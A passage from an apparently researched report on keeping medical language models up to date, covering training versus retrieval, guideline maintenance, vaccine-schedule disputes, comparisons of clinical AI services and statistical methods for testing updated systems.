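These gains show that the open questions were not simply too hard for small models. The models could use a new fact in a comparison or recommendation when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it through training.

The table also shows that small models answered only about 63% of the original questions correctly when given the right abstract, compared with about 95% when given the plain statement. Much of their difficulty was therefore in extracting the result from the abstract. A hospital that uses a small model could get better answers by storing a short, checked summary with each study.

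Reversing a comparison was hard for a different reason. The plain statement added only 16 points on reversed questions, less than any of the three training methods did, so some of the weakness on these questions comes from the models' reasoning rather than from how they stored the update.

The 34- and 40-point gains on recommendations probably overstate the benefit of giving a model the evidence. The evidence identifies the two treatments being tested, while a model trained on the result is given only the disease and stage. The trained model may reasonably recommend a third treatment, which is scored as neutral. The open comparison is a fairer test because every model is told which treatments to compare. In that test, the evidence still added about 20 points, while training added nothing.

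### Can the LLM judge be trusted?

GPT-4o scored the open comparisons and recommendations from 1 to 5, so the finding that training didn't help on them depends on how reliable those scores are. Thede and colleagues checked the scores' reliability in three ways.

Two clinicians first scored 100 answers with the same instructions. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 on comparisons and 0.62 on recommendations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4o's correlations with the clinicians' average were 0.83 and 0.64, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. On average, GPT-4o was off by 0.3 to 0.4 points when the clinicians gave the same score and by 1.3 to 1.8 points when they disagreed.

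The researchers also compared seven judges. On open comparisons, all seven sorted the updating methods into the same three groups, with supplied evidence at the top and AlphaEdit at the bottom. On recommendations, five of the seven reproduced the split between supplied evidence and the other methods. Each judge also scored ten answers five times and usually gave the same answer the same score.

This is good evidence for differences of 20 points or more, but not for ranking methods that differ by two or three points. The evidence is also weaker for recommendations. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians on which treatment a recommendation favoured only 51% of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 62% of the time. All 100 answers came from Qwen3-4B, so the check gives little evidence of how well GPT-4o judges longer or more polished answers from larger models.

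### Do the results apply to larger models?

Larger models also benefit from the right evidence, although they start from a higher level. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini on questions written from Cochrane reviews:

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
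| Up to three abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| The correct abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |

The search excluded the review on which the question was based, so it had to find other evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-5's two figures with abstracts are estimates from 500 questions that it first answered incorrectly. These estimates rest on the optimistic assumption that the added text wouldn't have made any of its correct answers wrong.

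In two studies of fact-checking, language models did much better with the correct evidence than with search results. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), models judging biomedical claims scored 0.33 without evidence, 0.34 with evidence from a PubMed search and 0.65 with the correct evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 81% of 63 general claims without evidence, 87% with the correct evidence and 38% with the results of a simple word search. The second study used a small sample and a crude search.

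Larger models use the evidence better. When *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents outside medicine, gave models the exact facts they needed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.0% of questions correctly and an 8-billion-weight model answered 78.6%. But in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, still made many errors when given the relevant report on a rare clinical case. In more than 40% of these errors, the model did a different task from the one it was given, such as recommending several treatments when it was asked for one decision.

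So supplying the right evidence very probably helps large models too, and for a fact newer than the training data, the benefit should exceed the six points that Claude Opus 4.8 gained. It is less certain whether large models can reason with facts learned through further training, which MedKIT didn't test. In FineTuneBench, the commercial models that memorized the most guideline changes applied far fewer of them to patient cases, so size alone probably doesn't give a model this ability.

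### Can models reject outdated advice?

MedKIT mainly tests whether a model can learn something new. Thede and colleagues left out the 154 comparisons on which studies disagree, including cases where newer evidence contradicts older evidence. DriftMedQA, which Wu and colleagues built in 2025, tests instead whether a model will reject the wrong version of a recommendation.

The team took 195 recommendations from current guidelines on diabetes and on infections in people with HIV, and wrote an "outdated" counterpart for each. Some changed an age limit or a blood sugar threshold. Others replaced the treatment, or turned "may consider" into "should recommend". A language model then worked each version into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Ten of the 11 included a social or psychological factor, such as a patient who has already settled on a diagnosis.

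GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Ministral-8B had the highest rejection rate, 80%, but scored lower overall than GPT-4o, so it must also have rejected a lot of the current advice. Much of the difference between models therefore reflects how often they endorse advice, whether or not it has been altered.

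Wu and colleagues invented the outdated advice, which limits what the test can show about outdated knowledge. The recommendations may never have appeared in any guideline, so a model that accepted one may just have missed a small error rather than remembered old medicine. Wu and colleagues described the test more carefully in the published version of the study, where they renamed it ConflictMedQA and called the altered advice "incorrect".

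### Training a model to prefer current advice

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the right answer. Preference training also shows it a wrong answer to avoid. Wu and colleagues used a common form called direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimizes

L = −log σ(β · [log(p_new(w)/p_old(w)) − log(p_new(l)/p_old(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities the model assigns to an answer before and after training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change in probability counts.

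For pitolisant and daytime sleepiness, w could be "from six years" and l "adults only". Suppose training raises the probability of w from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of l from 0.6 to 0.2. The ratios are then 2 and 1/3, and the difference between their logarithms is log 6. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. Training rewards the model for moving away from the old limit as well as towards the new one, so the method suits medical reversals.

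Wu and colleagues tested DPO, alone and combined with retrieval, on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The combination gave the best overall score for all three. It also gave the lowest contradiction rate, which is the share of pairs where a model endorsed both versions, out of those where it endorsed at least one. For Llama 3 8B, this rate was 45% at first, 43% after DPO, 70% with retrieval alone and 26% with both. For Ministral-8B, retrieval alone raised it from 34% to 40%, while the combination lowered it to 10%.

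Retrieval alone may have backfired because the altered advice closely resembles the correct text. When the prompt contains a similar recommendation, a small model may treat it as confirming the altered advice and fail to detect the changed number. Preference training may have taught the models to detect such details.

Both methods did better in this test than they would in a hospital. The knowledge base contained only the 195 correct recommendations, and the search found the right one for 92% of scenarios. The team also trained the models on the same 195 recommendations, each paired with its old version, until the models told the two apart every time, so only the patient scenarios in the test were new to them.

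It is also unclear whether preference training is better than ordinary fine-tuning, because Wu and colleagues didn't compare the two. Thede and colleagues did, and found that DPO gained less than LoRA-Merge on MedKIT. But their rejected answers were just other labels, such as "superior" in place of "inferior", and they didn't test whether models reject outdated advice. *MediEval* proposes a variant of DPO that penalizes unsafe mistakes more heavily, which would suit changes such as a lower maximum dose.

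A hospital could build training pairs from the old and new versions of its guidelines. If the model had to be trained on new pairs after every change, it would have the same problem with forgetting as in other kinds of further training. A single round would be enough if the model learned to check any recommendation against the retrieved text, but confirming this would require testing it on recommendations outside the training set.

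## Who keeps the knowledge base itself up to date?

People do most of this work, and much of it is slow. Expert panels revise guidelines, regulators revise drug labels, and hospitals and companies copy the results into their own collections. The copying can take minutes, but one German cancer guideline took 20 months to revise. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked two models from 2025 to predict that revision. The models predicted only 37 to 40% of the changes, although they were good at extracting data from trials and finding errors in finished guidelines.

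### From a published trial to a searchable text

A retrieval system can find a trial's result in a guideline only after a panel revises its recommendation, a medical society publishes the text, and someone adds it to the knowledge base.

The guideline that Knauer and colleagues studied covers peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. It appears on Onkopedia, the guideline website of the blood and cancer specialists' societies in German-speaking countries. The previous version dated from 2021. Work on the revision began in February 2024, and the societies published it in October 2025. A trial published in the summer of 2021 could therefore have taken more than four years to affect the guideline, and most of that time passed before the revision began. The drafts stayed on internal servers, so no search tool could have found the new advice before publication.

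This is only one guideline, but the gap isn't unusual, given the median of 7.2 years between versions of nine NICE guidelines.

Indexing the new text is quick once someone has it. The larger delay at this stage is in noticing that a new version exists. If a hospital checks its sources every three months, a new document waits about six weeks on average. With weekly checks, the average wait is three or four days. A six-week wait matters little for a guideline that took years to revise, but much more for a drug label with a new safety warning, because a regulator can publish the label as soon as it makes its decision.

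A hospital could add new trials to its knowledge base directly instead of waiting for a guideline. The knowledge base would be more current but not necessarily more reliable, since larger trials often fail to confirm a promising early result. The model would also have to weigh conflicting trials itself each time a doctor asked a question.

### Living guidelines

A living guideline shortens the wait before a revision begins. The panel keeps searching for new evidence and revises a single recommendation when it meets agreed criteria, instead of rewriting the whole document every few years. In a living systematic review, the reviewers repeat their search at short intervals and add new studies to the combined result.

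Knauer and colleagues describe living guidelines as the preferred approach but point out that they take a lot of staff time. Someone has to keep searching even in months when nothing changes.

Living guidelines also make more work for anyone who keeps a copy. Half of the 1,182 recommendations in NICE's COVID-19 guidelines lasted no more than about two years. If all of them had started on the same day, a hospital would have had to process five or six changes a week. Many would have been small edits, but someone would still have had to check which ones affected patients.

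### Recording when a text applies

Most guidelines are written for people to read, often as PDFs. A machine-readable guideline stores each recommendation as a record with separate fields for the patients, the treatment, the dose and the dates. Software can then compare two versions and list what changed.

US drug labels are already partly in this form. Companies submit them to the FDA in a format called Structured Product Labeling, which marks each section and gives each version a number and an effective date. The text within each section is ordinary prose, so a program can find the section on children's doses but can't read the maximum dose from a separate field.

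A hospital can add its own dates to the statements it stores. Using the approval dates for pitolisant, its records might look like this:

| Approved use of pitolisant | Applies from | Applies until |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime sleepiness, adults only | August 2019 | June 2024 |
| Daytime sleepiness, from six years | June 2024 | |
| Cataplexy, adults only | October 2020 | February 2026 |
| Cataplexy, from six years | February 2026 | |

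For a question about date t, the software searches only the records for which

start ≤ t < end

and treats an empty end date as "still valid". A question about today retrieves the second and fourth rows. A question about a patient treated in 2025 retrieves the second and third. The filter runs before the search, so the language model doesn't have to work out which version applies, a task that models often get wrong.

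Each update therefore takes two steps. When the FDA extended the cataplexy approval to children, the hospital had to add the fourth row and enter an end date in the third. If it had forgotten the end date, both rows would have passed the filter. Some recommendations end without a replacement, for example when a drug leaves the market, so a system that removes old text only when new text arrives will keep them.

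### Asking a model to revise a guideline

Knauer and colleagues tested whether a model could do the panel's work. In August 2025, two months before the revision appeared, they gave the 2021 lymphoma guideline to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Both models ran in a "deep research" mode, in which a model searches the web many times and writes a long report. The team told them to look for trials, drug approvals and international guidelines published since June 2021 and to propose updates for each part of the text.

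After the official revision came out, two cancer specialists listed 30 changes of substance in it. A proposal earned one point if it fully predicted a change and half a point if it did so partly. The table shows the scores by topic:

| Topic | Changes | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and biology | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| First treatment | 8 | 44% | 56% |
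| Treatment after relapse | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Special cases | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 30 | 40% | 37% |

A third doctor, who didn't know which model had written which proposal, gave almost the same totals, 38% and 35%.

The models did best on prominent news, such as major trials and new disease classifications. They missed less prominent changes, including a new role for PET scans in staging and new evidence on radiation doses.

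They also tended to predict larger changes than the panel made. For example, they predicted that a newer drug combination would replace the standard chemotherapy, while the panel kept both as options. They also predicted that newly described molecular subtypes would determine treatment, but the panel used the subtypes only to classify the disease.

The o4-mini-high draft contained 62 factual errors and the Gemini draft contained 36. The o4-mini-high draft cited 12 studies that don't exist, and it became less accurate as it went on, with 11 of 13 trial results correct in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. About a fifth of each model's sources were news reports. Of the 26 publications that the panel newly cited, o4-mini-high found three and Gemini found one.

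These results are good evidence against letting a 2025 model revise a guideline unsupervised, but weaker evidence about newer models or easier updates. The panel had rewritten most of the document, and a living guideline would need much smaller changes. The study also had no human comparison, and a second panel of experts would probably not have made all the same 30 changes. GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote a correct update in the test by Zeng and colleagues, but its task was much easier because someone else had already found the evidence and decided that the recommendation should change.

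### Extracting trial data and finding errors

The same models did far better on narrow tasks. Knauer and colleagues gave eight model setups the names of 80 important cancer trials and asked for details such as the number of patients and the main result. With web search, o4-mini-high got 99.2% of the details right and Gemini got 94.8%, compared with 82.3% for Gemini without it. The two smallest open models, with 20 and 27 billion weights, scored below 20%, so a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers shouldn't expect it to recall trial data.

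The team then had Gemini look for errors in 28 Onkopedia guidelines that the societies had updated in 2025, and had o4-mini-high check Gemini's list. The guidelines had a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors each. The models also found mistakes that could affect care. One was an error in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in a type of leukaemia, that could make a high-risk patient look low-risk and change the first treatment. Another guideline still listed a maintenance treatment as "off-label" after the regulator had approved that use, so even a recently updated guideline can be less current than a drug label.

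Checking a guideline this way cost less than 50 cents, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the list. The team didn't search the guidelines for errors the models had missed, so a guideline may still contain errors even if the models find none.

A hospital could maintain its knowledge base in a similar way. A model could search for new labels and guidelines every night, extract the changes, and flag stored passages that no longer match. A doctor or pharmacist would then decide whether to replace those passages. This uses the models for the tasks they did well and leaves people to judge conflicting evidence.

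### When authorities disagree

An up-to-date document can still be wrong for a particular hospital. When the models in Knauer's study proposed standard treatments for a German guideline, they included belinostat and pralatrexate, which are approved in the United States, and darinaparsin, which is approved in Japan. This is another reason to record each document's country along with its dates.

Even within one country, official bodies can disagree. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a childhood vaccine schedule, traditionally on the advice of a committee of outside experts. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the whole committee and later appointed new members. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children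 aged 6 to 23 months, while the CDC left that decision to parents and doctors.

The gap widened in January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of recommended childhood immunizations from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. The AAP continued to recommend a broader schedule. Techdirt, which opposes the new policy, reports that the administration presented the change as matching practice in Denmark, a comparable wealthy country. A Danish official objected that Denmark has universal free health care and fewer serious cases of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against.

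The AAP and other medical groups sued, arguing that the government had broken the law on how agencies make such decisions. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked the changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The government appealed. Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports that the government asked for a faster hearing and that the medical groups accused it of delaying the case.

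President Trump signed an order in June telling the CDC to align its childhood vaccine schedule with an assessment that favoured fewer vaccines. In August he signed another, which recommended fewer vaccines for most children and asked parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. KFF judged in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) that the August order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, because courts had blocked similar actions and states were increasingly setting their own policies. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer felt able to refer families to the CDC, and some were writing their own guidance.

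Suppose a parent had asked in April 2026 about a vaccine that the CDC had dropped from its schedule in January. A system that always chose the newest CDC schedule would have retrieved the January version, even though a court had blocked it. To prevent this error, the record for each schedule needs a legal status, such as "in force" or "suspended by a court", as well as start and end dates. Someone also has to be able to restore an older version.

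Even with the right status, the software can't decide whether a doctor should follow the CDC, the AAP or the state health department, so the hospital has to choose in advance and record its choice. When the recommendations differ, a good answer would name the body the hospital follows and state what the others recommend, so that a family who has read different advice can understand why it differs.

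### How OpenEvidence and UpToDate maintain their sources

Many doctors leave this maintenance to a commercial service such as UpToDate, which has thousands of articles written by experts. The articles show when their authors last reviewed the literature and last changed the text. In October 2025, *Nagging questions about medical chatbots used by doctors* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that UpToDate was about to add Expert AI, a search tool that writes answers to doctors' questions. Expert AI can draw on the articles, but if the authors haven't yet revised an article, the tool's answer may also be out of date.

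OpenEvidence relies more on other publishers. By April 2026 it had licensed content from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals, NCCN, Wiley and Cochrane, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the service. These licences give it access to major guidelines and reviews, but its answers also depend on how soon it indexes new versions and whether it removes the old ones.

The company's chief executive has also confirmed that it trained its language model on the full text of NEJM, so what the model learned from older articles may conflict with the current database.

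An article about medical students' use of the service, also titled *OpenEvidence*, reports that the company updates its database regularly and marks some sources "New Research". The label shows that a study is recent, but not whether guidelines have adopted its result. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. An answer based on a well-designed trial can get a high grade even if the trial is out of date, so doctors also need to check whether newer evidence has replaced it.

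### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

In June 2026, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models outscored both services. The two services scored as follows against the general models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*:

| System | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Health conversations (HealthBench) |
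|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Each test had 500 questions, so Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on the exam was only three questions. The gaps on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI created with physicians, were much larger.

The team also used 100 questions that doctors at NYU had asked their hospital's own version of GPT. Three of 12 physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better than the two clinical services, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

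The first two tests, MedQA and HealthBench, have serious weaknesses. Both are public, so a general model may have learned the answers in training. Language models also graded the responses, and they may prefer responses that resemble their own. Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers raised similar concerns and that the researchers added the 100 doctors' questions in response.

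OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. It objected to the public tests and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

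The 100 doctors' questions are the best evidence in the study, because they weren't public and physicians rated the answers. But they came from doctors at one hospital who had chosen to ask a general model.

### Two studies that favoured the clinical tools

A second comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The study had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search.

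The physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer for accuracy in 38% of comparisons with Claude, 41% with Gemini and 45% with GPT-5.5. Many of the other comparisons were ties. On average across the three models, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 25 percentage points more often than the other model's. The gap was largest for the quality of sources, at 39 points.

OpenEvidence had approached the researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The company supplied the questions, recruited the physicians and ran the survey. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance and released the data. OpenEvidence also came first on questions from HealthBench,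 but its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14 points.

Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool did best. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence sample were much longer. Both results could therefore be right for the doctors each study sampled.

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), measured harm with a test based on real requests for specialist advice. Palmer reports July 2026 results in which four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6% for the general models. Most of the harmful errors were omissions of important advice. UpToDate Expert AI wasn't included.

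None of these studies was designed to test recent knowledge. MedQA dates from 2020, so its answers can't reflect later changes in medicine, and a tool that followed a newer guideline could lose points for it. Some of the real questions probably concerned recent changes, but the published results don't score them separately. Researchers could find out which service is more current by asking each one every week about a set of newly revised recommendations and recording how long it takes to give the new advice.

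## How is an updated medical system shown to be reliable?

A hospital or developer can test an update by putting the same questions to the old and new versions and having clinicians review every answer that got worse. This shows whether the update worked, but few studies measure whether patients benefit. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin et al., 2026) found 4,609 studies, of which only 19 were prospective randomized trials with real patients. Regulators in the United States and the EU judge a change mainly by its effect on safety, so replacing a document can require as much testing as changing the model's weights.

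### Four kinds of test question

An update should change some answers and leave the rest alone, so a good test checks both. For the approval of pitolisant in children with cataplexy, the questions might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | From what age does the label allow pitolisant for cataplexy? | Six years |
| Unchanged answer | What is the starting dose for adults? | 8.9 mg a day |
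| New clinical case | A nine-year-old weighs 30 kg and has cataplexy but no other illness, and takes no other drugs. What is the highest dose on the label? | 17.8 mg a day |
| Question to decline | What dose does the label give for a four-year-old? | None, because the approval starts at six years |

Each question whose answer has changed should be asked in several wordings, some starting from the drug and others from the patient. A few questions should be about the past, such as whether the 2025 label allowed the drug for an eight-year-old with cataplexy.

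Questions whose correct answers have not changed measure locality, which is whether an update leaves the model's other knowledge intact. The most useful ones are about closely related facts, because editing and fine-tuning often do the most damage there. After an update about one narcolepsy drug, for example, these would be questions about other narcolepsy drugs.

Testing the system on new clinical cases shows whether it can apply the update, in addition to reciting it. The models in FineTuneBench often couldn't apply the updates they were trained on. The people who write the test cases should not also write the training examples, because they might reuse the same phrases and patients.

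The team should count both how often the system answers questions it should decline and how often it declines questions when the answer is available. The first count is not enough on its own, because a system that refuses every question never gives a dangerous dose but is useless.

If the system uses retrieval, the test should also record which passages the search found and which ones the model cited, so that evaluators can distinguish search errors from model errors. The Yale-led evaluation recorded both.

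Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running the old version twice before the update shows how many answers change even when the model stays the same. If 40 of 400 answers switch between right and wrong across those two runs, 48 switches after the update would not be surprising even if the update had no effect.

### Why exam scores miss outdated knowledge

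Most questions in a medical exam are about facts that haven't changed for years, so a model's score depends little on whether its knowledge is up to date. Suppose 20 of an exam's 1,000 questions concern recently changed advice. One model gives all 20 new answers, another gives all 20 old ones, and both get 882 of the other 980 right. If the answer key is current, the up-to-date model scores 90.2% and the outdated one 88.2%. If the key predates the changes, the two scores are reversed.

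High exam scores are also weak evidence of how a model will do in a clinic. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They note that models now routinely beat humans on licensing exams, but that researchers know little about how this carries over to practice.

### How test questions leak into training

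Once a benchmark is public, websites, study forums and research papers copy its questions, and developers may later collect those pages as training text. The model can then recall an answer without knowing the medicine. If 20% of the questions have leaked and the model remembers them all, a model that would otherwise score 70% scores

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

Developers can search their training text for exact copies, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

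Test questions can also influence a system without entering its training data. If a team tries 20 versions of a search tool on the same 400 questions and keeps the best, it partly selects the version that happens to suit those questions. In tests of updates, training examples and test questions often come from the same guideline, and a language model that writes both may produce pairs that differ by only a few words.

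The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for companies that sell AI medical devices, recommends that developers not have access to test data. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The guidance also recommends that companies that reuse a test set explain how they will avoid learning too much about it.

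Updates offer another safeguard because some test questions can be newer than the model. A question written this week about a label from this week can't have been in the training data of a model released last month. The question loses this protection once the team publishes it or uses it for training.

### An example with 30 repaired and 18 broken answers

Suppose a hospital puts 400 questions to its system before and after an update. The old version answers 300 correctly and the new one 312:

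| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 282 | 18 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy has risen from 75% to 78%, a net gain of 3 percentage points. To find out whether this could be chance, the hospital can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. The test ignores the 352 questions on which the two versions did equally well and compares the number of repaired answers, b, with the number of broken ones, c:

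χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

If the update made no overall difference, each of the 48 changes would be equally likely to be a repair or a break. A statistic of at least 3.0 would then occur about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the gain isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. If the true gain is 3 points and the same share of answers changes, the hospital would need a little over 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

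Combining all the questions can also hide the update's effects. Suppose the correct answers to 100 of the 400 questions had changed and the other 300 had not. If all 30 repairs were in the first group and all 18 breaks in the second, the update fixed 30% of the answers it was supposed to change and broke 6% of those it should have left alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result. The hospital should therefore analyze the groups separately, even though the combined test found nothing significant.

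A clinician still needs to review the 18 broken answers, whatever the p-value. One might be a correct answer that the grader misread, and another might double a child's dose, which thirty small improvements wouldn't make up for. The review may also reveal a common cause. If six of the 18 come from one badly split dosing table, the hospital can repair the table and test the system again, preferably with some new questions.

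### An example with no serious errors in 300 cases

Suppose clinicians then check the system's answers to 300 independent cases and find no serious error. This doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no error in 300 cases is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an updated system makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 cases without a serious error. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If a hospital uses the system to answer 2,000 similar questions a day, it can't rule out 20 serious errors a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

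The calculation works only if the cases are independent. If the team wrote 30 cases and reworded each one ten times, the ten versions may succeed or fail together. The test then provides little more evidence than 30 cases would, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. This problem affects published tests too. DriftMedQA's 4,290 scenarios come from only 195 recommendations.

The cases must also resemble the questions that users really ask. A clean result on adult patients provides little evidence about children's doses.

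Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice 80% of serious errors, 300 cases count as only 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

### Can a language model do the checking?

Checking 3,000 answers takes clinicians a long time, so researchers often use an LLM to grade them instead. In MedKIT, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. In the work by Zeng and colleagues, however, physicians were somewhat stricter than the LLM judge.

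Overall agreement is a poor measure when serious errors are rare. Suppose that clinicians find 20 dangerous answers among 1,000. A judge that approves all 1,000 agrees with the clinicians 98% of the time and catches none of the dangerous answers. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves an answer. In this example both are 0.98, so κ is zero. A more useful figure for safety is the share of dangerous answers that the judge flags. To estimate it, clinicians have to read a random sample of the answers the judge approved as well as those it flagged.

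Judges can be out of date too. If the judge and the tested model both learned that pitolisant is only for adults, the judge may mark the old answer right and the new one wrong. The FDA asks device makers about a similar problem, namely whether errors in how they decide the right answer are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them. Giving the judge the current label should help. Human reviewers need it too, since a doctor who hasn't heard about the February approval could make the same mistake.

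### Evidence from trials and real patients

The survey by Chen and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. The team used language models to help with the review. Of the studies, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used data from real patients. The last group includes 19 randomized trials, which make up 0.4% of all the studies. Other reviews now cite the figure of 19 trials.

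At least a quarter of the studies had a sample of fewer than 30. Even if a study that small finds no serious errors, it can't rule out a serious error rate of 10%. About two thirds of the models tested were from OpenAI, so there is less evidence about models from other developers.

Reviews of single fields have also found few trials. KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) describes a worldwide search that found 14 randomized trials on digestive diseases, ten of them still under way. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* covers 19 published trials of all kinds of AI, eight of which used language models. Eleven of the 19 reported a positive main result, and the median trial had 335 participants. If half the participants in a trial of that size received care with AI and none were seriously harmed, the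 true rate of serious harm could still be almost 2%.

Trials are especially important because doctors and patients can misuse or ignore a good answer. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined studies of clinicians who worked with language models. They called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommended trials at several hospitals, within normal working routines and with safety among the main outcomes.

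There is also little trial evidence on methods for updating. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, found mostly benchmark and development studies. The studies differed too much to combine, and they reported safety inconsistently. Many used invented or selected cases, which may make the systems look better than they would in routine care.

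*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rates AI tools for liver disease on a five-level scale. Level 1 means the developers had tested the tool on their own data, and level 5 means the tool had demonstrably helped patients or the health system. None of the representative tools reached level 5. Most analyze images or laboratory data, so the finding is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that a tool can progress far without proof of benefit.

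Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* that, on the available evidence, language models should not give routine clinical advice without a clinician's supervision. This conclusion is reasonable for updated systems too, because a successful update doesn't remove a system's other weaknesses.

A trial also tests only one version of a system. By the time the results appear, the developer may have replaced the model and a medical society may have revised a guideline. Repeating the trial after every new drug label is impractical. Instead, a hospital could rely on a trial to show that the system helps patients, then require each update to do at least as well as the trial version on a fixed set of tests. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than a new trial, since test scores may not predict what happens to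 patients.

Researchers could also run a trial in which clinics add a revised guideline to their systems a few weeks apart, in random order, and compare how often prescriptions follow the new advice. The delay would be acceptable for a minor change in dosing schedule, but not for an urgent safety warning.

### Monitoring after release

Before release, a hospital can run the new version on real questions for a week or two without showing its answers to doctors, so nobody acts on a mistake. After release, clinicians can review a sample of the answers.

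Random checks can take weeks to find rare errors. If 1% of the answers contain a serious error and clinicians check 50 a week, there is a 13% chance that they will find none in the first four weeks (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). It makes sense to check every answer on the updated topic at first, and to ask the system the same small set of test questions every day. If the system gives the old age limit for pitolisant again, the hospital can look for a restored file or a failed index within hours.

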